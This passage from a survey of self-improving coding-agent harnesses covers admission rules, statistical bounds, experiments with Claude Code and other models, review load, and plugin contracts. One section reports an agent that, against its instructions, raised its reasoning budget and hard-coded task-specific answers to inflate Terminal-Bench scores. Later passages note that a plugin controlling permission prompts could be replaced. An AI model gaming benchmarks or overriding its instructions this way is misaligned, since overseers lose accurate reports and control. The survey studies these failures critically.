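The term β<sub>s,s</sub> measures how sensitive the whole update process is to its data. Measuring it would mean swapping one of the round's tasks for another, rerunning everything that followed, and seeing how much the result changed. A small code edit doesn't guarantee a small β<sub>s,s</sub>, because replacing one task might have led the agent to a completely different edit.

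The system has to check that losses stay within the permitted limits, which can be harder than checking gains. If the total loss over 20 changes must stay below 5 points, each change may lower the score by only a quarter of a point. Confirming that for a single change takes nearly a million tasks. Keeping an old version of the harness and comparing the current one with it directly takes far fewer, about 2,400 for a 5-point limit.

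### The capacity of what the agent can reach

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies what happens if an agent can keep enlarging the set of predictors it could become. This set contains every predictor that the agent could reach through changes its own decision rule would approve. The paper measures the set's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. A set with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, including noise.

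Their theorem states that the reachable family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever distribution the examples come from. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the validation examples are independent of the training examples.
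- Each prediction is simply right or wrong.
- The agent changes one aspect of itself at a time, such as its architecture or its update rule. If it changes several, the theorem applies to everything they can reach together.
- Any limit on capacity covers the whole reachable family. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many simple versions can form a complex family.
- Only the number of examples counts, not the computing time.

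The proof applies the classical VC theorem to the reachable family. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that classifies points on a line using a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree. A higher degree never fits the existing data worse, so each step can look like an improvement. The family stays learnable if the degree has a maximum, but otherwise its capacity can grow without limit.

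They also propose a two-gate admission rule. A change must improve the validation score by more than a set margin, and the new version must belong to a family whose capacity was limited before anyone saw the validation data. With capacity limit *K* and *n* validation examples, the margin must cover an error that grows with √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*). The agent can then reuse the validation set, and with high probability every accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount τ. This also limits the number of changes, so an agent that starts with an error rate of 50% and uses a τ of 5 points can accept at most ten.

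A harness of limited size has a finite number of versions, so it always falls on the learnable side of the line between finite and infinite capacity. That makes the distinction less useful for coding agents than it sounds. The only general limit on the VC dimension of the family a context file creates is the number of bits the file can hold, which is about 82,000 for a 10-kilobyte file. The real capacity must be much lower, since many different files make the model behave the same way, but nobody has a good way to calculate it. Wang and colleagues leave open the problem of how to build reliable estimates for agents that change several parts at once. The theorem gives a reason to limit the total size of what an agent may write, but it doesn't show which components to close.

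*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the argument to human corrections. An agent whose capacity is large compared with the number of corrections can treat each one as a special case and leave its general behavior unchanged. For example, an agent told not to run `pytest` in SymPy might add an exception for that command and keep guessing the test runner everywhere else. The paper supports this with a small synthetic study, not with evidence from coding agents.

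### Repairing failures without breaking successes

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several of MOSS's developers separate the effect of a change on tasks that the agent was failing from its effect on tasks that it was getting right. Let *Z* be the current failure rate, *L* the contribution to the overall score from the failing tasks, and *D* the average size of the change on the successful ones. Then

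overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a change adds 5 points to the overall score by repairing failures. If results on the tasks it already passes shift by 5% on average, the net gain is at least 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 points. If they shift by 10%, the change could lower the score by as much as 1 point.

Cai and colleagues turn this into a rule for accepting changes. The measured *L* must reach one threshold, the measured *D* must stay below another, and the guaranteed gain must remain positive after subtracting possible measurement errors. They call the rule Two-Gate, as Wang and colleagues call theirs, but it has no capacity limit. If its conditions hold at every step, the guaranteed gains add up over a series of accepted changes, even though each change depends on the ones before it. The system must collect new data after every acceptance, because the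 old data describe the previous version's failures and helped to select the new version.

An admission rule can only accept changes the agent proposes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good enough change, ten attempts have only a 40% chance of producing at least one, however good the testing is.

Cai and colleagues also show that their rule stops accepting changes when an agent is already good. *D* counts improvements and losses alike, and the rule treats the whole permitted shift as a possible loss. With pass-or-fail scoring, a permitted shift of 5%, and a total measurement error of 5 points, the rule rejects every change once the agent solves about 90% of its tasks. A second version of the rule subtracts only the losses observed in the candidate, so it can accept further improvements.

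Confirming those improvements takes many runs. If *u* is the distance from a perfect score, Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case any reliable procedure needs at least *Z*/(10*u*) runs. The theorem requires *u* to be at most half of *Z*, so it applies only when failed runs earn some partial credit. The bound is also small. With *Z* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.01, it is two runs. The result shows only that the required number of runs must grow as an agent approaches a perfect score. Their own procedure needs far more runs. The number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow with 1/*u*², so halving *u* multiplies the total number of runs by about 16.

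A cautious rule can reject many useful changes, as an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows. Cai and colleagues had an agent make 288 attempts at improving its harness and checked each candidate on 48 validation tasks. They then ran the candidates three times on each of 56 separate tasks. About a third met the target there, but the validation rule had accepted only two. The rule rejected one candidate whose repaired failures contributed an estimated 14.6 points on the validation tasks, because the lower limit of the estimate was 3.8 and the rule required 5. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points for that candidate on the 56 separate tasks.

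The rule seems to have missed at least one real improvement for lack of evidence, but it may not have missed dozens, because the target was loose. The target allowed results on previously successful tasks to shift by 50% on average, so a candidate could meet it and still make the agent worse unless the agent was failing more than 90% of its tasks.

### How much feedback a memory needs

Benchmarks provide a score for every run, but a personal assistant may have only its user's occasional complaints. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, divide the shortfall of such an agent into three parts:

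- Approximation error is what the best harness of the permitted kind would still get wrong.
- Generalization error comes from having too little feedback to find that harness.
- Optimization error arises when the update method fails to make the best use of the feedback it has.

Gan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how context works, text can only select among behaviors the language model already has, while code can produce others. In their tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, stating a preference in the context reduced violations of a sign-off rule from 100% to 0%, but left violations at 44% for a rule that required a running total of payments. There were no violations of the second rule when the harness computed the total. Letting the agent change code can therefore expand what it can achieve, whether or not it makes good changes harder to find.

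For generalization, they consider a memory with *L* statements, *n* pieces of feedback divided equally among them, and feedback that is right with probability ½ + γ. The expected error is at most

*L* exp(−2γ²⌊*n*/*L*⌋)

where ⌊*n*/*L*⌋ is the number of pieces of feedback per statement, rounded down. More statements cover more preferences, but each has less evidence behind it. With ten preferences and 200 pieces of feedback that are right 80% of the time, the combined limit on the error is 0.50 for five statements and 0.27 for ten. At 20 statements it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

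Their experiment showed a similar pattern. Violations fell from about 77% with no memory to 20% with ten statements, then rose to 25–27% with 20 to 150 statements. But they made the longer memories by repeating some statements from a fixed pool, without reducing the feedback per statement. The rise could instead mean that long or repetitive instructions distract the model, which would support the MOSS developers' concern about fixes that pile up.

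The optimization theorem covers update methods that would move away from the best available harness even if they started there. Under its assumptions, such a method settles on a worse harness, and more feedback doesn't eliminate the difference. Gan and colleagues tested four methods over 24 interactions. The best two ended with violation rates of about 48%, compared with 88% without memory and 7% when the context correctly stated all five preferences.

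The feedback withheld details of two of the five preferences, so this gap isn't clear evidence of a flaw in the methods. If all five applied equally often, violating only those two would give a rate of 40%. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because a version that received complete corrections but rewrote its entire memory each time ended at about 78%.

### Where real use breaks the assumptions

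*Related tasks.* All these guarantees require tasks to be independent or limit how closely they can be related. Tasks from the same repository share code, tests and conventions, so an edit that helps with one will often help with others. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 repositories. If the repositories were equal in size and results within each had a correlation of 0.1, the 500 tasks would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. Wei and colleagues recommend treating related sessions as a group.

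Work also changes over time. A team may finish a migration and start on a new service, and results on the old tasks are then weak evidence about the new work. Cai and colleagues account for this by subtracting the amount of change in the task distribution from the guaranteed gain. The agent can cause such a change, because users who notice that it has become good at refactoring will probably ask it to do more refactoring.

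The scorer can be wrong too. If its error for any harness is at most η, Wei and colleagues add 2η to the gain a change must show. With an η of 3 points, accepting a change with a measured gain of 10 points takes about 3,700 tasks instead of 600. With an η of 5 points or more, no number of tasks is enough to accept that change. If all of the roughly 82 flawed problems that OpenAI's reviewers found in SWE-bench Verified could produce a wrong score, η would be about 16 points.

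The most basic difficulty is finding enough new tasks. A developer who gives an agent ten tasks each working day would take 12 weeks to collect 600 and about 13 years to collect 33,000. Even the 80 tasks of the exact test would take eight working days, so if the agent can write a change in minutes, checking it would take up most of the adaptation time. The developer would also have to restore each project to its earlier state and run both harnesses on it. A vendor with many users could collect the tasks much faster, but it would be measuring the change's effect on the average user. A hook that replaces unusual test commands with `pytest` might pass such a test and still break every session in SymPy.

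## Whether accepted changes help on later work

A change can pass review or score well and still make no difference to the next task. Treude and Baltes tested twelve changes on later issues. Nearly all of the changes came from the /retro sessions, in which Claude Code reviewed its own work.

### Twelve changes in fresh sessions

Of Claude Code's 125 proposals, 101 responded to something that had happened in the session, and five were only indirectly connected to the session. The other 19 were unrelated to it, and 18 of these recommended lint checks, which look for style errors and likely mistakes. Under the /retro instructions, a repository without such checks counts as a finding, so the agent often recommended them even when their absence had caused no trouble.

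The researchers had Claude Code implement 24 proposals. Each proposal had to respond to an event in the session, persist in files the agent was allowed to change, and target an action the researchers could recognize in later sessions. Thirteen dropped out because Claude Code had changed nothing in the permitted harness files or because no other issue reproduced the problem. The researchers tested the remaining 11, plus a pre-commit check that they wrote themselves after Claude Code's permission system blocked the agent from adding it.

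For each test, they chose another issue from the same repository and confirmed that its container reproduced the problem. They ran five fresh sessions with the change and five without it, and counted how many repeated the action that the change should have prevented. They tested one change on two issues, which brought the total to 13 tests. In five of these, at most one session without the change ran into the problem, so there was almost nothing to prevent. In another, the pre-commit check was in place, but no session read or ran it. The remaining seven tests were informative.

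| Repository | Change | Repeats without the change | Repeats with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | CLAUDE.md line naming `bin/test` | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy | List of three failing tests | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy | Plugin that repairs a data file, and a script that compares failures with a list | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx | List of failing tests, with AGENTS.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx | List of failing tests, with CLAUDE.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
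| SymPy | List of failing tests in two packages, and a script | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| pytest | List of three failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Every change except the first concerns tests that fail before the agent has edited anything, for example because an installed package has an incompatible version. When the agent encounters such a failure, it often reruns the test on the unmodified code to check whether its own edit caused the failure. A list of known failures should make this rerun unnecessary.

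Two changes eliminated the repeated action, one reduced it, and four did neither. The result for the SymPy line is unlikely to be luck. If the line had no effect, the chance that all five repeats among the ten sessions would occur in the five without it is 1 in 252. The same calculation gives 1 in 12 for each of the two Astropy changes, which is weak evidence for either one alone. None of the changes clearly improved the agent's patches. In every test, the two harnesses differed by at most one in how many sessions solved the issue.

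### Coverage as an explanation

Treude and Baltes suggest that the results depend on coverage, meaning whether a change addresses the specific problems that come up in later sessions. SymPy uses `bin/test` for every issue, so a line naming it stays useful, but a list of failing tests helps only if later sessions run those tests. The SymPy list covered two packages, but the later sessions tested others. The pytest list covered one test file, but the failures appeared elsewhere. The agent consulted the list in every counted session that had one, so it wasn't ignoring them.

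The sample can't establish that coverage caused the difference. It has seven informative tests with about five sessions on each side, and the researchers sorted the changes into covered and uncovered after labeling the outcomes. The changes also differ in form, since one is an instruction about a command, several are lists and some include scripts. The Astropy plugin doesn't fit the pattern well. Repeats fell from five to two, even though neither the plugin nor its list covered the failures that occurred in the sessions.

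Coverage also overlaps with the measured outcome, because an agent that meets an unlisted failure has good reason to check it against the unmodified code, and the study counts that check as a repeat. A stronger test would use the same issue and the same kind of list throughout, and vary only whether the list included the failures the sessions would meet.

Such changes may help less often than even the successes suggest, because the researchers deliberately chose issues where the problem could arise. Treude and Baltes also cite a text adventure experiment that tested six methods for carrying experience from one part of the game to another. Agents using these methods all made less progress than an agent that didn't update its memory.

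### Side effects

The second line of the CLAUDE.md file that fixed SymPy's `pytest` problem was an instruction to run the project's lint checks before finishing. The agent ran them in every session with the file, and the median time rose from 88 to 156 seconds. The checks may be worth the extra minute, but they are unrelated to finding the test runner. A reviewer who approved the file for its first line would also have accepted the slowdown.

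One of the Sphinx lists did more harm. It included an instruction to treat any unlisted failure as a result of the agent's own edits. On an unrelated Sphinx issue, four of the five sessions with the list compared test results with those from the unmodified code, while none of the five without it did. The median time was 245 seconds with the list and 82 seconds without it. The list was meant to spare the agent this checking, but it led to more because it was incomplete.

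Time also rose in the SymPy and pytest tests where the lists missed the failures, but fell by 5 to 28 seconds in the other four informative tests. Treude and Baltes cite an earlier study of 124 pull requests that found a slightly larger drop, with Codex's median time falling from 99 to 70 seconds when it had the repository's context file, AGENTS.md.

### Writing an update and benefiting from it

If a change doesn't help, the fault may lie with the model that wrote it or with the model that has to use it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured these separately. They let one model attempt a series of tasks while another, the updater, revised the harness from the results. Let Δ(*f*, *e*) be the gain for agent *f* when *e* is the updater. Then:

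- The updating ability of *e* is the average of Δ(*f*, *e*) over three fixed agents.
- The benefit to *f* is the largest Δ(*f*, *e*) over three fixed updaters.

The agent attempted each task before the updater saw the result, so the scores reflect how earlier lessons affected later work. The experiment used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use; and SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use skills in various fields.

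The choice of updater made little difference. On each benchmark, the best and worst of seven updaters were at most 3.1 points apart, and their ranking changed between benchmarks. Qwen3-235B was the best updater on SWE-bench Verified, with an average gain of 8.2 points, and the worst on MCP-Atlas, with an average gain of 0.6. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, was the best on SkillsBench. For one task there, it wrote a skill with the same steps in the same order as Claude Opus 4.6's, and either skill raised Opus's score on the task from 0.67 to 1.

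The benefit varied much more between agents. The last two columns show how often each agent loaded at least one skill on SkillsBench and, when it did, how often a judge model rated it as following the instructions.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified before, and gain | SkillsBench before, and gain | Loaded a skill | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6%, +4.4 | 0.0%, +5.8 | 25% | 14% |
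| Qwen3-235B | 20.7%, +19.3 | 4.7%, +1.1 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2%, +15.8 | 0.0%, +7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0%, +2.4 | 5.8%, +15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2%, +2.8 | 24.4%, +3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2%, +2.6 | 25.6%, +5.8 | 96% | 76% |

On SWE-bench Verified, models of middle strength gained the most. Minhua Lin and colleagues explain that strong models have less room to improve, while weak models often don't load a skill, or load it and then stop following it. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's score for following a skill fell from 0.52 just after loading it to 0.13 at the end of the task. Opus 4.6's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

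This explanation is only partly convincing. The rates at which models loaded and followed skills come from SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6 and more than Sonnet 4.6, even though Opus still had plenty of room to improve. The comparison of Qwen3-235B with Opus supports the explanation better. Both loaded skills equally often, but Qwen3-235B followed them less than half as often and gained almost nothing. For someone who already uses a strong model on repository work, the most relevant figures are the gains of 2.4 to 2.8 points for the three Claude models. These may be slightly overstated, since each is the best result from three updaters.

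### Nine models improving one harness

The updaters on SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench could change only skills, and the choice of updater seems to matter more when it can rewrite code. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same simple harness, with a shell tool and a way to submit answers. Each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve the harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The updaters could test their versions on 160 tasks, and the final score came from 448 others. Gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points, a much wider spread than among Minhua Lin and colleagues' updaters.

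| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| After GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| After Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| After Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Built by people, one for each field | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The largest gain, GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6 points, came mostly from search. The overall score appears to be an average of five benchmarks, two of which test search. If so, search accounts for about 13 of those points. GPT-5.6 Sol's main additions included tools for searching the web and reading pages, which the starting harness lacked. As with SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, much of the improvement came from starting with a weak harness. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness beat the one built by people by only two tasks out of 64.

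Huang and colleagues also report early saturation, in which a model quickly finds a good harness and then often makes it worse. They infer this from Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which had the highest best-so-far scores on the 160 test tasks, averaged over the run, though neither had the highest final score. This evidence is indirect, because a best-so-far score can't fall to reveal a decline and comes from different tasks than the final score. Larger budgets also improved the final results of both models tested with them, including GLM-5.2. A late decline is still plausible, because each run ends with the last version of the harness instead of the best one.

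The overall score can also rise while the score on one type of task falls sharply. When the researchers repeated the process with GLM-5.2 as the agent and Qwen3.7-Max as the updater, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, a loss of 17 tasks out of 64.

The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. When choosing tasks for Evo-Bench, Huang and colleagues removed those where harness quality made no difference and favored those where it made the most. They judged this using harnesses written by four models, and three of those models then took the top three places, so the selection may have favored them. They ran each experiment once, and Evo-Bench doesn't yet include coding tasks.

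Cost wasn't closely related to quality. Updater calls cost more than $500 in GPT-5.6 Sol's run, while GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points for under $40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for under $1.

Vaughan (2026) describes *HarnessDev*, a benchmark in which models first create a harness and then improve one. The harnesses that models created were worse than mature human-built ones on coding, search and research, but equaled or beat them on writing and machine-learning experiments. Gains in the improvement stage were unstable and carried over only partly to held-out tasks. They also depended strongly on which model ran the harness, which agrees with Minhua Lin and colleagues' finding about agents.

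### A thousand harness experiments

Some changes raise a score because they contain the answers. In *What 1,000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, the developer megadragon9 describes letting an agent improve a harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0 over about six weeks. The agent's instructions prohibited task-specific prompt logic and changes to the model's reasoning budget, but after two and a half hours the agent had made both.

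It had raised the reasoning setting from low to medium and added code that looked for phrases from particular tasks. If the task mentioned the file `/app/summary.csv`, the harness supplied date ranges for the summary, such as August 6 to 12, 2025, which could be wrong for a different log file. If the task mentioned an "overfull hbox", a layout fault in the typesetting system LaTeX, the harness gave the model the name of the file to edit and the location of the permitted synonyms.

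The developer also had trouble deciding which changes to keep. At first, a candidate replaced the current harness if it solved more tasks, so a version that fixed two and broke one would pass. A stricter rule required at least one new success and no losses. In one series of experiments, that rule rejected 217 candidates, and megadragon9 thinks only some of them were worse.

Noise could cause this. If a harness has an 80% chance of repeating each earlier success, then even with no change it would fail at least one of four such tasks in 59% of runs, and at least one of 12 in 93%. The early experiments used four or five tasks, and the later ones used 12 to 14 with repeated runs. With so few tasks, a loose rule lets real losses through and a strict one rejects almost everything, as expected from the formal bounds.

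Most candidates may be no better than the harness they would replace. In *HELIX* (2026), Pi solved 50 of 100 tasks. Only two of 64 evolved harnesses solved more, and 23 solved none. One of the two that beat Pi solved 52, a margin that could easily be luck. Different harnesses did best on different benchmarks.

### How a changed harness becomes less predictable

A harness is predictable if its behavior on past tasks is a good guide to its behavior on the next one. Changes to the harness can make it less predictable in at least four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

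| Cause | What researchers or developers have observed | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Task-specific hints in a harness; gains that carry over only partly | How much of a typical accepted change is overfitted |
| Stale instructions | Agents that follow outdated files | How quickly instructions go out of date in normal use |
| Interacting changes | Components that do worse together than one does alone | How conflicts build up over months |
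| Different machines | Failures and checks that depend on installed software | How one changed harness behaves on many developers' computers |

The most direct evidence is for overfitting. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Agentic Harness Engineering on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and a budget of five attempts per task. When the system could use the benchmark's tests as feedback, the average score for one attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7%, or about two tasks out of 89. Without the tests, it fell from 68.2% to 67.4%. GPT-5.4's score fell particularly far, from 75.3% to 69.7%. The paper also reports limited generalization to tasks outside the search.

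They then spent the same budget on five independent attempts at each task with the original harness. The average was 82.0% when they used the tests to choose the answer and 72.3% when the model had to choose. Developers rarely have a complete set of tests in advance in everyday work, so the lower figure is a fairer comparison for harness changes. However, five attempts cost roughly five times as much on every task, while a better harness can be reused. Yike Wang and colleagues also found a setting where changing the harness worked well. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where fitting one game closely is the aim rather than a fault, adapting the harness to each game improved the result by 80% over repeated attempts with a fixed harness.

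Sometimes most of the gain carries over to held-out tasks. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a run on planning tasks in which Kimi K3 gained 0.058 on the development tasks and 0.049 on the held-out ones.

*Stale instructions* can mislead an agent badly, as when Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an old AGENTS.md. The incomplete Sphinx list had a similar effect, though it was not out of date. *DREvo* (2026) argues that stored experience may also become stale when the harness changes. For example, a lesson about shortening SymPy's test output by hand is useless once a wrapper tool does it. None of these studies followed a context file through months of ordinary work, so they don't show how often someone should review it.

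When changes interact, the results of separate tests can't safely be added up. In Agentic Harness Engineering, the new memory did better on hard tasks when tested alone than as part of the full harness. EvoHarnessBench (2026) reports a related problem, forgetting, as tools, skills and agents are added to the harness in stages. In Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to interference by sending search, office and general tasks to different prompts and tools, but a task sent to the wrong place would then get the wrong instructions.

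Other interactions are plausible but have not been demonstrated. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a new verifier could raise the pass rate by accepting underspecified solutions, or that a new tool format could save tokens while weakening permission boundaries. In both cases the score would improve, so a test that measures only task success would miss the damage.

The same change can behave differently on *different machines*. Many of the failures in Treude and Baltes's sessions came from the installed versions of Python or the documentation package docutils, or from an outdated data file. A list of these failures describes one installation, but a developer could commit it to a repository that colleagues use with other versions. The study shows that such a list can fail on another issue, but every session ran in a container, so it doesn't measure what happens on another computer.

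Two papers offer some evidence on whether a harness can move between programming languages or models. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) ran the same improvement method with several languages and models, and found that 20% to 40% of each resulting harness was specific to one language's tools and conventions. A harness can move between models more easily. In *TTHE* (2026), a harness that DeepSeek had developed for a batch of database questions raised GPT-5.5's score on that batch from 36% to 68%. But because the questions were the same, the result doesn't show that the harness would help with new ones.

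## Checking, loading and undoing a change

Sessions with Treude and Baltes's incomplete list of failing Sphinx tests took three times as long on an unrelated issue. A reviewer would be unlikely to predict that slowdown from reading the list. Different checks catch different faults, but every check before general use adds to the adaptation time.

### One hook, from diff to removal

The agent has written the hook from the SymPy example, which replaces `pytest` with `bin/test` in every shell command. It submits the change as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. The times below are estimates that assume a five-minute review and use the median of 88 seconds for a SymPy session without a change.

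| Step | A fault it could catch in this hook | Time added before general use |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The hook is in the user's general settings and would run in every project | 5 minutes, plus the wait for a reviewer |
| Automated tests | The hook alters a command that only searches for the word "pytest" | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Trial | `bin/test` rejects options that the model often uses | About 15 minutes for ten sessions in a row |
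| General loading, in stages | A colleague's machine has a different setup | As long as the stages last |
| Monitoring | SymPy renames its test runner months later | None |
| Removal | Other parts of the harness have come to rely on the hook | None |

A human reviewer can judge whether a change makes sense and whether it applies too widely. But a diff shows only the edited lines, and the damage may be elsewhere. *Engineering the harness*, by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of an agent that renames a data field in one service while two others still read the old name.

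The simplest automated test is a smoke test, which runs the new code once to see whether it finishes without an error. A replay reveals more, because the harness runs the hook over the shell commands from past sessions and lists those it would have changed. The altered search for "pytest" stands out in such a list even if the reviewer missed it in the code. AWS Greenlight is a preview service that checks agents' tool calls against company rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), teams can similarly see which recorded calls a proposed rule change would block before they accept it.

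Automated tests should run before human review because machine time costs less than a reviewer's time. Claude Code proposed 38 executable checks to Treude and Baltes, and 29 of them could not have reported a failure in the environment as it stood. A test could have flagged those 29 before anyone read them.

A trial of five sessions with the hook and five without can show whether the failed `pytest` calls stop and whether sessions slow down. It's too small to show that the agent solves more tasks, and it will probably miss rare faults. If the hook breaks one session in 20, there is a 77% chance that five sessions will all miss the fault. It takes 59 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

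Loading in stages limits the damage from faults that the trial missed, but it also delays their discovery. Suppose a team runs 400 sessions a day, a hook breaks 1% of them, and the team takes a day to react after the first failure. If every session loads the hook, the first failure comes after about a quarter of a day, and about four more follow before the team reacts. If only 5% of sessions load it, the first failure takes about five days to appear, but there will probably be no second one before the team reacts. The team finds the fault almost five days later but avoids about four failures. The delay is worth accepting if a failure can delete someone's work, but not if the session only has to be retried.

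### How much one person can review

Claude Code made 125 proposals in Treude and Baltes's 30 sessions, or about 4.2 per session. If each proposal took five minutes to review, review would take about 21 minutes per session, roughly 14 times as long as the median SymPy session. The five minutes is an assumption, so the table shows how the load changes with the review time per proposal.

| Review time per proposal | Review time per session | Sessions covered by one hour of review |
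|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 minutes | 14.4 |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 7.2 |
| 5 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.9 |
| 15 minutes | 63 minutes | 1.0 |

A person can approve a line in CLAUDE.md in well under five minutes. Reviewing the 1,364-line shell tool from Agentic Harness Engineering would take far longer, since five minutes would leave about a fifth of a second per line.

The load matters most when it exceeds what the reviewer can handle. A developer who runs eight sessions a day gets about 33 proposals. An hour of review a day covers 12 of them, and the other 21 join the queue. After five days, about 107 proposals are waiting, enough for almost nine more days of review. A change the agent wrote in a minute may then take two working weeks to reach the harness, and the wait keeps growing. Making the agent faster at noticing faults or writing fixes would only lengthen the queue.

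Discarding the 29 checks that couldn't have reported a failure would reduce review time to 16 minutes per session, but eight sessions would still take more than two hours to review. Larger savings would require fewer proposals or proposals that take less time to check.

### Components with fixed contracts

A change is quicker to check if the harness limits what the change can do. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) builds harnesses from processors, pieces of code that receive an event and can pass it on, change it, split it, block it or stop the run. Each processor attaches to one of eight hooks, and each hook's contract specifies what the processor may modify.

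| Hook | What a processor may change |
|---|---|
| Start of a task | The system prompt |
| Start of a step | The structure of the conversation history |
| Before a model call | The latest user content; it may also append one user message |
| After a model call | The response and its tool calls |
| Before a tool runs | The tool's input and the approval flag |
| After a tool runs | The tool's result |
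| End of a step or task | Nothing |

The harness checks the contract each time a processor runs and raises an error if the processor has changed anything the contract doesn't allow. Each processor passes on the same type of event it takes in, so the agent can insert or remove one without breaking the connections between the others. If two processors do the same job, the agent can put them in a group that allows only one of them at a time.

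In this system, the SymPy hook would be a processor that runs before a tool. A reviewer wouldn't have to check whether it rewrites the system prompt or hides part of a test result, because the contract rules out both. But the crude version that alters a search for "pytest" would satisfy the contract, which allows any change to a tool's input at this hook. The contract also lets the processor change the approval flag, which could affect whether a command needs a person's consent. The contract covers only the event, so code that also wrote to an unrelated file could satisfy it.

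*HarnessX* acknowledges that type safety doesn't guarantee safe behavior. A new processor therefore comes with a smoke test and a manifest of the tasks it should affect. The model that wrote the candidate later reviews it, and then a fixed program applies the final checks. The program rejects any candidate that fails a task the harness had previously solved, much as *Self-Harness* requires regression tests. The paper claims that this prevents regressions even if the model makes mistakes. However, the program can detect regressions only on tasks it has recorded, and noise can make it reject harmless edits, as with megadragon9's strict rule.

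Contracts let the harness test in seconds whether a processor fits, but it still has to run the tasks to look for regressions, which takes more compute. One round on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, used 103 tasks with two attempts each and generated about 10 million tokens of traces. HarnessX improved results in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 14.5 points across all 15. Those gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the contracts contributed.

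HarnessX can also keep an edit that helps some tasks and harms others. It makes a separate version of the harness and sends each task to the version that has done best on similar ones. The SymPy hook, for example, could load only where `bin/test` exists. Each version then needs testing only on its own tasks, but someone has to maintain several versions and the rule that chooses between them.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extends the plugin approach to nearly the whole harness. According to the company, plugins supply the models, tools, sandboxes, storage and control loop of DeepSeek Harness, while a small kernel called Cordis loads and unloads the plugins and manages their dependencies. noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) counts 56 services in the documentation, 26 of them meant as extension points. The interface allows six named actions on an existing service. A reviewer can therefore check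 which service a change affects and which action it performs before reading any code. Creator mode lets users test plugins in memory and combine them.

DeepSeek Harness's plugins also include its approval policies and sandbox providers, according to an article on Habr. An agent that is allowed to replace any plugin can therefore replace the one that controls when it must ask for permission. The plugin system makes such a replacement easy to see, but someone still has to forbid it. DeepSeek Harness is also a developer preview whose interfaces will keep changing, so a plugin that works with one release may need to be checked again for the next.

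### Proof before loading

A contract limits where a change can act. A harness can go further and load a change only if a verifier proves that it obeys specified rules. In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) apply this check to the policies an agent writes for its own execution in ext, a harness from the University of Texas at Austin. They point out that Claude Code and Codex use fixed settings for things like when to compact the context, how to summarize it and how much reasoning to use. An agent knows more about its current task than the harness's developers did, so it may be able to choose these settings better.

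The model for this is eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, where a faulty program could crash the machine. As Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) explains, the kernel checks each program when it loads and rejects any that fail its safety checks, so the person loading a program doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. That is appealing for a harness, where a person, a reliable model or an unreliable one might have written the policy.

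A rule might require that a compaction policy never delete the user's original request. A test would check this on a number of conversations, while a proof would cover every conversation the policy could encounter. Once the verifier had established the rule, a reviewer wouldn't have to check it again for each new policy, and the proof might take less time than a single trial session.

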